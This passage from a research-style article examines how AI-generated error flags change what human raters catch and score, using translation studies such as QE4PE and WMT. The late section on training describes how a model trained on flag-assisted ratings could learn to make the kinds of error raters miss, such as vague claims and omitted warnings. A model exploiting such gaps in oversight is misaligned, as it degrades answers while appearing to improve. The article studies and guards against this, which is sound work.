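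Withholding correct flags also lowers the recall raters experience. If the model catches 75% of the seeded errors and the developer withholds one correct flag in five, recall falls to 60%. Raters who notice may trust the flags less and read more carefully, which would make the test understate displacement. The developer should withhold only a small share of flags and, if the interface displays recall, calculate it from the flags raters see.

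The developer can withhold different flags from different raters, so that the same error is flagged for some and unflagged for others. The experiment then provides every quantity in the break-even rule, so the developer can work out whether the flags are worth showing despite any displacement.

Having every rater work in both conditions removes differences in skill from the comparison. But a rater who has got used to flags may read an answer without flags differently, and a fixed order mixes the effect of flags with that of practice, as in both X-ray studies above. If the developer uses this design, half of the raters should start with flags and half without. In either design, the developer has to keep the seeded answers out of the data used to train or compare models.

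### Choosing errors that raters might miss

Many rating projects already hide obvious errors in the work to catch careless raters. These attention checks are poor tests of displacement, because a rater can notice a glaring error while skimming. Suppose half of the seeded errors are glaring and raters find 98% of them with or without flags. If flags lower detection of the other half from 50% to 40%, the overall detection rate falls from 74% to 69%. That drop is half as large, so the developer would need more than three times as many errors to detect it.

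Raters can also miss an obvious error planted as a check for reasons other than skimming. In *Real-World Summarization*, one check was a sentence describing views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the checks, and a common problem was marking too much text as wrong, which isn't a sign of skimming.

A glaring error might draw attention away from subtler ones nearby, much as a flag could. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined this in AI systems reviewing scientific papers that each contained four planted errors, graded subtle, clear or blatant. The systems found 45% of errors when the worst of the other three was blatant and 50% when it was clear. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so there may be no effect. Because every paper contained four errors, the experiment could not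 measure the effect of other errors simply being present. Similarly, a flag experiment without an unflagged condition cannot measure the effect of flags being present.

Good seeded errors look plausible and can be caught only by checking them against a source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on short financial reports, used a figure from an earlier quarter, a year-to-date total in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, swapped digits and a ratio calculated from the wrong number. Mistakes that the model being rated has made and experts have corrected are even better. The developer should pilot the errors on raters who see no flags and choose mostly those that about half of the raters find. An error that nearly everyone or nearly no one finds is of little use for measuring displacement.

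The test should include omissions and give raters a separate place to report them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the seven planted errors that every AI system missed were all pieces of information deleted from a paper. The mix of planted errors should match the mix in real answers as closely as possible, or the overall result will apply only to the test.

### How many errors the test needs

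Suppose raters find half of the unflagged errors without flags, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 40%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number needed in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* is 0.50 and *p₂* is 0.40. The first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives 384. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 388, so the developer should plan for about 390 in each condition. Detecting a fall to 45% would require about 1,560 in each condition.

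Each of the 390 observations is one rater encountering one unflagged error, so flagged errors don't count. If 60% of the seeded errors are flagged, raters in the flagged condition have to encounter about 975 seeded errors in total to reach 390 unflagged ones.

The calculation also assumes that every result is independent, but one rater's results tend to be alike because careful raters find more errors than careless ones. To allow for this, the developer multiplies the calculated number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of unflagged errors each rater meets, and *ρ* measures how alike one rater's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different raters' results) to 1 (identical). The table gives the number of raters needed in each condition.

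| Unflagged errors per rater | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 94 | 110 |
| 10 | 39 | 57 | 75 |
| 20 | 20 | 39 | 57 |

At *ρ* = 0.10, doubling the number of errors each rater sees from 10 to 20 reduces the raters needed per condition by only 18. Once each rater sees a fair number of errors, it is better to recruit more raters than to give each one more errors. The test also needs many different errors, because if a hundred raters all see the same four, the results mostly reflect how hard those four are to catch.

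A small test can easily miss displacement. With 100 independent results per condition, an observed difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points. The developer should report that margin, since "no significant difference" could mean that flags are harmless or that the test was too small to detect the harm.

### A worked case with translators

The richest text data on this question come from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six of them first corrected the experiment's machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Another 24 then corrected the same machine translations under four conditions, and the remaining 12 judged a sample of the results.

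One group in each language saw no highlights. A second saw "oracle" highlights on passages that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed, which roughly approximate the output of a very good detector. A third saw highlights from a program trained on errors that people had marked, and a fourth saw highlights where the translation model was uncertain. Sarti and colleagues ranked the translators by speed in a practice task, then randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each condition in each language.

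The translators were editing rather than rating, so an edit stands in for a reported error. To see whether highlights changed what people edited, the researchers compared edits to the same passages by translators who had seen highlights and translators who had seen none. For example, they took the passages highlighted for the Dutch oracle group and calculated how much of those passages the Dutch translators without highlights had changed. They did the same for the text outside those passages, which makes it possible to test for displacement by comparing edits to the same unhighlighted text with and without highlights nearby.

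Sarti and colleagues give the share of highlighted characters that translators edited, P(E|H), and a ratio, Λ_E, of that share to the share edited outside highlights. Dividing the first by the second gives the amount of editing outside highlights:

P(E|not H) = P(E|H) / Λ_E

The share of characters edited outside the highlighted passages is 0.26/4.33, or 0.06, for the Dutch oracle group and 0.28/2.55, or 0.11, for the Dutch translators without highlights. The same calculation gives the following shares for every group.

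| Source of highlights | Italian, highlights shown | Italian, not shown | Dutch, highlights shown | Dutch, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier translators (oracle) | 8% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Trained program | 14% | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Model's uncertainty | 11% | 4% | 8% | 12% |

The Dutch translators who saw highlights edited less of the surrounding text than those who saw none, which looks like displacement. The Italian translators who saw highlights edited more of it than those who saw none, perhaps because the highlights made them suspicious of the whole translation. The pattern was the same for medical abstracts and social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors might explain the difference between the languages.

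But each group had only three translators, so the habits of a few individuals could produce the same pattern. Groups with highlights edited between 9% and 16% of the text in both languages. The groups without highlights were further apart, at 5% for Italian and 14% for Dutch. All three rows of the table use the same two baselines, so they aren't independent evidence.

Much of the editing in the Dutch baseline, where translators saw no highlights, came from one person. This average-speed translator changed 19% of the medical text and 32% of the social media posts, compared with 2% and 7% for the fast translator and 10% and 18% for the slow one. The fast and slow translators who saw highlights edited the unhighlighted text about as much as translators of the same speed who saw none. The apparent displacement in Dutch may therefore reflect one person who edits heavily. All the translators later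 worked on another set of texts without highlights, and comparing each translator's editing in the two tasks would help separate habit from the effect of highlights.

People can edit more text without checking it better. The Italian translators who saw uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much text as those who saw none. But in the sample the judges examined, the translations from the group with highlights averaged 42 major errors, compared with 19 for the group without highlights and 55 for the original machine translation.

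### The seeded errors in the translation study

The researchers also put 13 critical errors into the texts in both languages, such as a missing negation, swapped numbers or a wrong acronym. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and the groups with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. The table splits the errors by whether they were highlighted. Each cell gives the average share corrected by translators without highlights, then by those with highlights.

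| Error highlighted in | Oracle | Trained program | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages | 63% → 79% (4 errors) | 61% → 78% (6 errors) | 44% → 60% (13 errors) |
| One language only | 40% → 55% (8 errors) | 21% → 52% (4 errors) | – |
| Neither language | 0% → 58% (1 error) | 39% → 36% (3 errors) | – |

Translators corrected more of the highlighted errors, although some of the gain may come from how lightly the Italian baseline group edited. The bottom row, which shows the test for displacement, contains only four results. Two of them concern a wrong acronym in a sentence with a second seeded error, and the published figures seem to combine the two errors, one of which was highlighted in one language. The other two results do not have this problem. The number of translators who corrected an unhighlighted addition to the text fell from six of six to three of six, while the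 number who corrected another wrong acronym rose from one of six to two of six.

These results are consistent with either strong displacement or none. In each condition, translators encountered seeded errors 78 times, far fewer than 390, and most of those errors were highlighted. Withholding highlights from a random half of the 13 errors would have made the test much more informative.

Most of the translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Their belief that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors is hard to reconcile with the higher correction rates, so a developer shouldn't rely on raters' own accounts of whether flags help. Some translators said that the highlights had missed errors, which led them to start "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". If they did, seeing the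 highlights fail led them to pay more attention to the unflagged text, as missed faults did in the alarm experiments.

### Time, gaze and mouse movements

Seeded errors show whether raters miss more mistakes in unflagged text, but not what the raters did differently. Measures of the rating process can help explain the result. They also cost less to collect on every job, so it is tempting to use them instead of seeded errors.

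Total time is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to interpret. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a mammogram study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, radiologists took 29.4 seconds per case alone and 30.8 seconds with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Their gaze had shifted towards the cancers and away from the rest of the breast, but this couldn't be seen from the total time. A rater could likewise spend the same time on an answer while moving most of it to the flagged passages. Time also depends on the material. Two-thirds of the translators who saw highlights were slower with them than without on medical texts, some taking twice as long, and the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Total time can still rule out a proper check when it is too short, such as thirty seconds for forty sentences.

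Detection can fall sharply while eye movements barely change. When the readers studied by Taib and colleagues had AI help, their detection of unmarked cancers fell by 32 percentage points, but their fixations fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Matsumoto and colleagues found that boxes made radiologists look at more of the lungs, including the radiologist who missed nearly all the unmarked abnormalities. However, the gaze figures come only from X-rays with a correct box, so they don't show how this radiologist searched the other X-rays.

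Eye tracking can show that a rater never read a sentence, but it also can't show that the rater checked the facts in it. Researchers who use eye tracking usually assume that people look at what they are thinking about. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking* (2022) notes strong evidence for this in reading, except that eye movements don't reflect retrieving something from memory. A rater who reads "Atlantic" and recalls that Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific is checking the sentence from memory, so eye movements wouldn't reflect the check.

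Mouse movements are much cheaper to record. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers judging AI answers and used webcams to track their gaze. The mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long answers, because people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. Scrolling records could therefore show that the end of a long answer never appeared on the screen, or appeared for only a second, but they are of little use for an answer that fits on one screen.

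On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answers at all. None of them saw flags, so low attention to the end of an answer isn't in itself a sign of displacement. Seeded errors should appear equally often at each position in both conditions, or this ordinary decline in attention will distort the comparison. Webcam data also need heavy filtering. Chang and colleagues removed 24 of their 83 workers after checking the quality of their gaze data and their written summaries.

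For factual answers, the most informative record may be which sources a rater opens. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* had to look up each line of a company's accounts with a tool, so the researchers could count its lookups as checking effort. A rating interface could log each source a person opens and the sentence it belongs to. A lookup for an unflagged claim is better evidence of checking than a long gaze. But a missing lookup may only mean that the rater knew the answer, and a rater can open a page without reading it. Counting the places where raters comment, as with the distinct lines in code review, can also miss checking, because people may check a passage and have nothing to say about it.

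These measures are most useful alongside the seeded errors. If raters with flags miss more of the withheld errors than raters without flags and also scroll past them faster, they are probably skipping the text, and a required first review or more paid time might help. If they miss more errors but spend as long on those sentences and open fewer sources, they are probably reading the sentences and assuming they are true. The first remedy to try would then be showing raters the flags' recall, with examples of what the model misses.

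## How pre-marked errors change the ratings

Developers use finished ratings to rank systems and train models, so they need to know how flags affect those ratings, even if flags help raters find errors. In a well-documented case from machine translation, GPT-4 marked suspected errors before professional translators rated the translations.

### How error span annotation works

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year and bases its official ranking on human ratings. In its most detailed rating method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained raters mark each error and record its type and severity. A formula then usually subtracts five points for each major error and one point for each minor error.

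Kocmi and colleagues designed error span annotation as a cheaper method that doesn't require MQM training. The rater compares a translated segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph, with the original and highlights each error. Minor errors are weaknesses in style, grammar or word choice. Major errors seriously change the meaning or make the text hard to read. If the translation leaves something out, the rater marks a "missing" tag.

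The rater then scores the segment from 0 to 100, where 0 means it preserves none of the meaning, 66 means it preserves most of the meaning, and 100 means it is perfect. One rater gave 70 to a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data instead of the verb for going in.

Raters choose this score themselves rather than calculating it from the marks. They do so just after reviewing the errors, which is meant to make their scores more accurate. Flags can therefore lower a score both by adding errors to the record and by giving the rater a worse impression of the segment.

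### The same task with flags

Zouhar and colleagues tested pre-marked errors on English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation. They used 207 segments, averaging 18 words, each with 13 translations (12 by machines and one by a person). Professional translators corrected GPT-4's error flags and then scored the segments. The unaided ratings came from an earlier experiment by Kocmi and colleagues on the same translations.

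| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Share of marked errors rated major | 37% | 46% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Agreement between raters on scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Agreement with the same rater's scores two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The final record contained more than three times as many errors when translators were shown flags as when they weren't, but GPT-4 had already supplied 1.51 flags per segment. The translators deleted some and added their own, and ended with almost the same total. Zouhar and colleagues also report that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Most of that drop comes from GPT-4's marks, since the translators saved only 6 seconds per segment, or about 10%.

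The two groups were also different people. Without flags, eight bilingual speakers marked 0.45 errors per segment, and a second group of ten translators marked 1.00. WMT's own MQM raters had marked 3.37. Differences between the raters, rather than the flags, may therefore explain some of the increase from 0.45 to 1.63.

The fall in scores is harder to explain that way. The ten unaided translators marked more errors than the unaided bilingual speakers but still gave an average score of 84.5, so both groups' averages were well above 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the flags made raters think more about the negative aspects of the translations. The lower scores could be more accurate if unaided raters overlooked real errors, or less accurate if the translators who saw flags accepted false ones.

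### Seeded errors without flags

Zouhar and colleagues checked whether raters were paying attention by replacing part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". They kept GPT-4's flags on other errors but left the random words unflagged. Each rater saw both the damaged and the intact version. Kocmi and colleagues had used the same kind of check with both their own method and MQM.

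| | Nonsense marked | Intact version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Error span annotation without flags | 56% | 86% |
| MQM without flags | 76% | 78% |
| Error span annotation with flags | 71% | 76% |

Raters with flags marked the unflagged nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for raters using the same method without flags. Displacement should have lowered the rate, so this is evidence against a large effect. The evidence is weak because the two unaided groups differ by 20 percentage points, more than the 15 points between the groups with and without flags, and because random words are glaring enough to notice even while skimming.

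Raters with flags did worse on scores, however. They gave the intact version a higher score in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for raters without flags. Perhaps the flags had already settled their opinion of the segment, so one more error made less difference. Raters using error span annotation can also lower a score without highlighting anything, which may explain why the group without flags did so much better on scores than on marks. Because the ranking uses the scores, the encouraging result for marks isn't enough for a designer to rely on.

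Raters reacted to the program's failures, accepting 84% of the flags in documents just before a seeded error and 73% in documents just after one. They also made about as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning, so they didn't become more complacent, but they could have relied too much on the flags from the start.

### Segments with no flags

GPT-4 flagged nothing in 24% of the segments, and raters marked no errors in 88% of these. Zouhar and colleagues take this to confirm that the flags had high recall, but raters who barely searched could also have produced this result. If 12 of every 100 such segments contained errors, the raters found all of them, but if 40 did, they found less than a third.

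WMT's MQM ratings make the first explanation plausible for these segments. The MQM raters found no errors in 31% of all segments, so most of the 24% that GPT-4 left unflagged may have had none. In the other 69%, the raters marked nearly five errors per segment on average (3.37/0.69), while GPT-4 averaged about two flags per flagged segment (1.51/0.76). Many of the errors GPT-4 missed were therefore probably in segments it had flagged.

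Raters also added few marks to segments that already had flags. They added none to 81% of segments with one flag and none to 65% of those with four, and some of the marks they did add were flags they had moved. Displacement is most likely in these segments, but the unaided groups marked no more than one error per segment in total. The raters with flags may therefore have missed many errors, but perhaps no more than they would have missed without flags.

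More experienced raters kept searching when they had flags. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional MQM raters flags from two programs, one of them based on GPT-4. For every 100 flags in Chinese-to-English translations, the raters deleted 29 and added 174 errors, ending with roughly 245. In English-to-German translations, they deleted 25 and added 202, ending with roughly 277. Both totals are close to the 270 errors per 100 flags they had marked without help. But each rater had already rated the same translations without flags and may have remembered some of the errors.

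Even these raters accepted some false flags. When Riley and colleagues inserted fake major errors among other people's marks, raters kept 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one rater kept 79%.

Zouhar and colleagues propose saving up to 24% of the budget by not sending unflagged segments to raters, which means nobody would check those segments for errors. When they gave these segments a score of 100, the order changed for only one of the 78 pairs of systems. But they compared the result with a ranking based on flag-assisted ratings. If raters had missed errors in the unflagged segments, both rankings would contain the same mistake.

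### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement between raters is a common sign of quality. Flags raised agreement on the scores that raters gave directly from 0.38 to 0.53, where 1 means that two raters put the segments in the same order. When Zouhar and colleagues calculated scores from the marks instead, agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which they attribute to the shared flags. Some of the agreement on direct scores may also come from shared mistakes, because the raters had all seen the same flags before scoring.

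Averaging many ratings removes individual mistakes but not shared ones. If raters' scores vary around their average by *s* points, and flags shift them all by *b* points from the correct score, the typical error of an average of *n* ratings is:

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose unaided raters vary by 15 points but are right on average, while raters who see flags vary by only 8 points but score 5 points too low on average.

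| Ratings averaged | Typical error without flags | Typical error with flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

In this example, flags make a single rating more accurate, but the average of seven or more ratings is more accurate without them. Real unaided raters also share some biases, so their error wouldn't shrink to zero.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, found that language models made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers when marking passages. But a model's flags reach every rater on the project, so its mistakes can affect many more ratings than one crowd worker's can.

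To test accuracy, a developer has to compare the ratings with a standard that the flags haven't influenced. Zouhar and colleagues compared theirs with WMT's MQM ratings and found a correlation of 0.29 with flags and about 0.24 without, which suggests a small gain in accuracy. This gain can't be compared directly with the rise in agreement, because they used a different measure of correlation. Riley and colleagues also found that flags generally brought raters closer to the ratings of other people who had worked in two passes without a program's help. Both results are better evidence for flags than agreement among raters who saw the same flags.

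Like agreement, a stable ranking doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a method can be consistently wrong. Zouhar and colleagues checked how often a ranking based on a few segments matched the full ranking from the same method. With ten segments, the two matched 84% of the time with flags and 82% without. Rankings based on GPT-4's flags, with no human involved, matched 86% of the time.

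### Favouring systems built on the same model

Flags are a bigger problem when they lower some systems' scores more than others, because a shift of 5 points for every system would leave the ranking unchanged. GPT-4 supplied the flags and was also one of the translation systems being compared. It came first both in the ranking from flag-assisted ratings and in the one from the flags alone. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that their method favours systems built on the model that does the flagging.

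The result alone doesn't prove this, since GPT-4 may have translated very well. But WMT's MQM raters had ranked the human translation above every machine translation. A plausible mechanism is that a model that gets an idiom wrong when translating may get it wrong again when checking the translation, and leave the error unflagged.

Suppose two systems each make 200 errors. The critique model flags 40% of errors from the system it is related to and 70% of errors from the other. Raters accept all of these flags and find 20% of the remaining errors. They will record 104 errors for the related system and 152 for the other, although the two are equally good. Raters working without flags who found half of all errors would record about 100 for each.

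Zouhar and colleagues also advise against using these ratings to evaluate programs that detect translation errors. GPT-4's error detector would have an unfair advantage, because many of the "human" marks came from it. Training a new detector on the same ratings could teach it to overlook the errors that GPT-4's detector missed.

### What WMT did next

Pre-marking seems to have remained an option rather than becoming WMT's standard method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional raters used error span annotation for most language pairs and MQM for two. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes rating software that can show pre-marked errors, and WMT chose this software for its 2026 evaluation. However, WMT's plan for that evaluation (WMT, 2026) announces a different change, showing raters several translations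 side by side. WMT's instructions for developers of automatic evaluation programs (WMT, 2026) also name this method, which is called contrastive error span annotation.

Showing raters several translations at once saved more time than the flags did, and it doesn't need a model to mark errors. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English-to-Japanese translations one at a time or in groups. Showing three at once cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points. The researchers expected that finding an error in one translation would help raters find it in the others, but raters marked fewer errors per segment (1.5 instead of 1.9), so they may have checked each translation less thoroughly.

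The 2025 results show why WMT needs human ratings that don't depend on automatic scores. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among their draft translations. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. If those raters had started from errors flagged by a program similar to the automatic scorers, their ratings might have been less likely to reveal this gap.

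### Training on assisted ratings

Biased ratings may produce the wrong winner in a comparison of finished systems. In training, they can also change what the model learns to do. Suppose a critique model flags factual errors well but rarely flags missing warnings. Raters catch 50% of each without its help, but 90% of the factual errors and 20% of the missing warnings with it.

Average detection rises from 50% to 55% if the two types are equally common, so a test of the flags that counted all errors together would find an improvement. But if each error a rater catches lowers the answer's score by one point, and the reward model learns these scores accurately, a factual error lowers the score by 0.9 points on average and a missing warning lowers it by 0.2. A change in the model's style that removes one factual error and leaves out four warnings then reduces the expected penalty by 0.1 points,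 so training will reinforce the change. With unaided raters, the same change would raise the penalty by 1.5 points, and training would discourage it.

The table shows one possible result of such training.

| | Errors before training | Caught by raters | Errors after training | Caught by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| Missing warnings | 100 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
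| Total | 200 | 110 | 160 | 46 |

According to the ratings, errors have fallen by 58%, but they have actually fallen by 20%, and answers leave out more warnings than before. Raters now catch 29% of all errors, down from 55%, because the model now makes mostly the kind they miss. A developer who measured the flags' effect only before training would not know about these changes.

Real models can do well on common translation errors and almost completely fail on other kinds. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared errors marked by four language models with those marked by people, on a scale from 0 (no matching marks) to 1 (a perfect match). For mistranslations, two people matched each other at 0.37, and the models matched people at 0.32 to 0.37. For punctuation errors, people matched each other at 0.28, but the models matched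 them at only 0.02 to 0.06. No model's marks matched people's on text left untranslated, where people matched each other at 0.12. The models were also much worse on minor errors than on major ones. These were not the strongest models available in 2026, and the measure combines missed errors with false flags, so it doesn't show what share of the errors the models found.

Whether a model would learn to exploit such a gap depends on how flagged and unflagged errors are related. A model that learns to check its sources might make fewer of both, since both can come from careless work. The harm is greatest when a model can avoid flagged errors by making unflagged ones, for example by replacing precise claims with vague ones that nobody flags. Consistent misses are more dangerous than random ones because they push the model in a particular direction, while random misses mostly make the training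 signal noisier.

McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models such as CriticGPT may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make the trained model worse. Because of the cost, they didn't compare models trained on ratings made with and without critiques, and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

One experiment by McAleese and colleagues suggests that helping raters can improve training. Contractors who compared critiques of code with a deliberately inserted bug could see a description of the bug, and they agreed with each other more than contractors who compared critiques of unmodified code. Critics trained without the inserted-bug data did much worse, even at finding natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the lower agreement produced a worse reward model. But the two sets of training data also contained different code, so the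 experiment can't isolate the effect of the help. The description was also almost certainly correct, because the person who inserted the bug wrote it, so the experiment gives little reassurance about flags that consistently miss some types of error.

### Safeguards for assisted ratings

The first safeguard is to flag errors with a model that is neither being rated nor being trained by the developer. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using two models to generate the flags. This should reduce bias towards any one system, but models from different developers can miss the same errors. All four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested failed on untranslated text, so combining their flags would not have helped there. A developer should choose the second model by testing whether it catches the types of error the first one misses.

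The second is to log the flags. For each rating, the developer should save every flag as the rater first saw it, the critique model's version and settings, and whether the rater kept, changed or deleted the flag. Errors that raters found themselves should have their own label. If the critique model later turns out to miss a type of error, the developer can identify the affected ratings and have people redo them. The developer can also use the log to find raters like the one who kept 79% of the fake errors, by occasionally planting a false flag and removing it from the record afterwards.

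The third and most important is an unaided sample. The developer sends a random share of the work, perhaps one answer in ten, without flags to raters from the same pool. This sample should include answers in which the critique model found nothing. The developer then compares the two sets of ratings for each system and type of error. If flags lower one system's average by 5 points and another's by 2, they have changed the difference between the systems by 3 points, even if agreement is excellent.

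A small sample could miss such a change. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each system has 200 unaided ratings, the margin of error on the 3-point change is about 4 points, no matter how many flag-assisted ratings there are. The margin would be smaller if different people rated the same answers with and without flags, because differences between answers would cancel out.

Adding the unaided ratings to the training data is not enough to remove the bias. If a fifth of the ratings in the example above are unaided, raters catch 82% of factual errors and 26% of missing warnings overall. Training would still reward a model for making one fewer factual error even if it left out three more warnings. The unaided ratings are more useful for finding the types of error that flags cause raters to miss. The developer can then improve the critique model or have raters check for those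 errors separately.

Unaided raters miss errors too, so a difference between the two sets of ratings doesn't show which is right. Experts should check some of the answers where the ratings differ, and the developer should seed errors of each important type in the answers given to both groups of raters. The developer should also repeat the comparison during training, because the model's mix of errors changes as it learns from the ratings.
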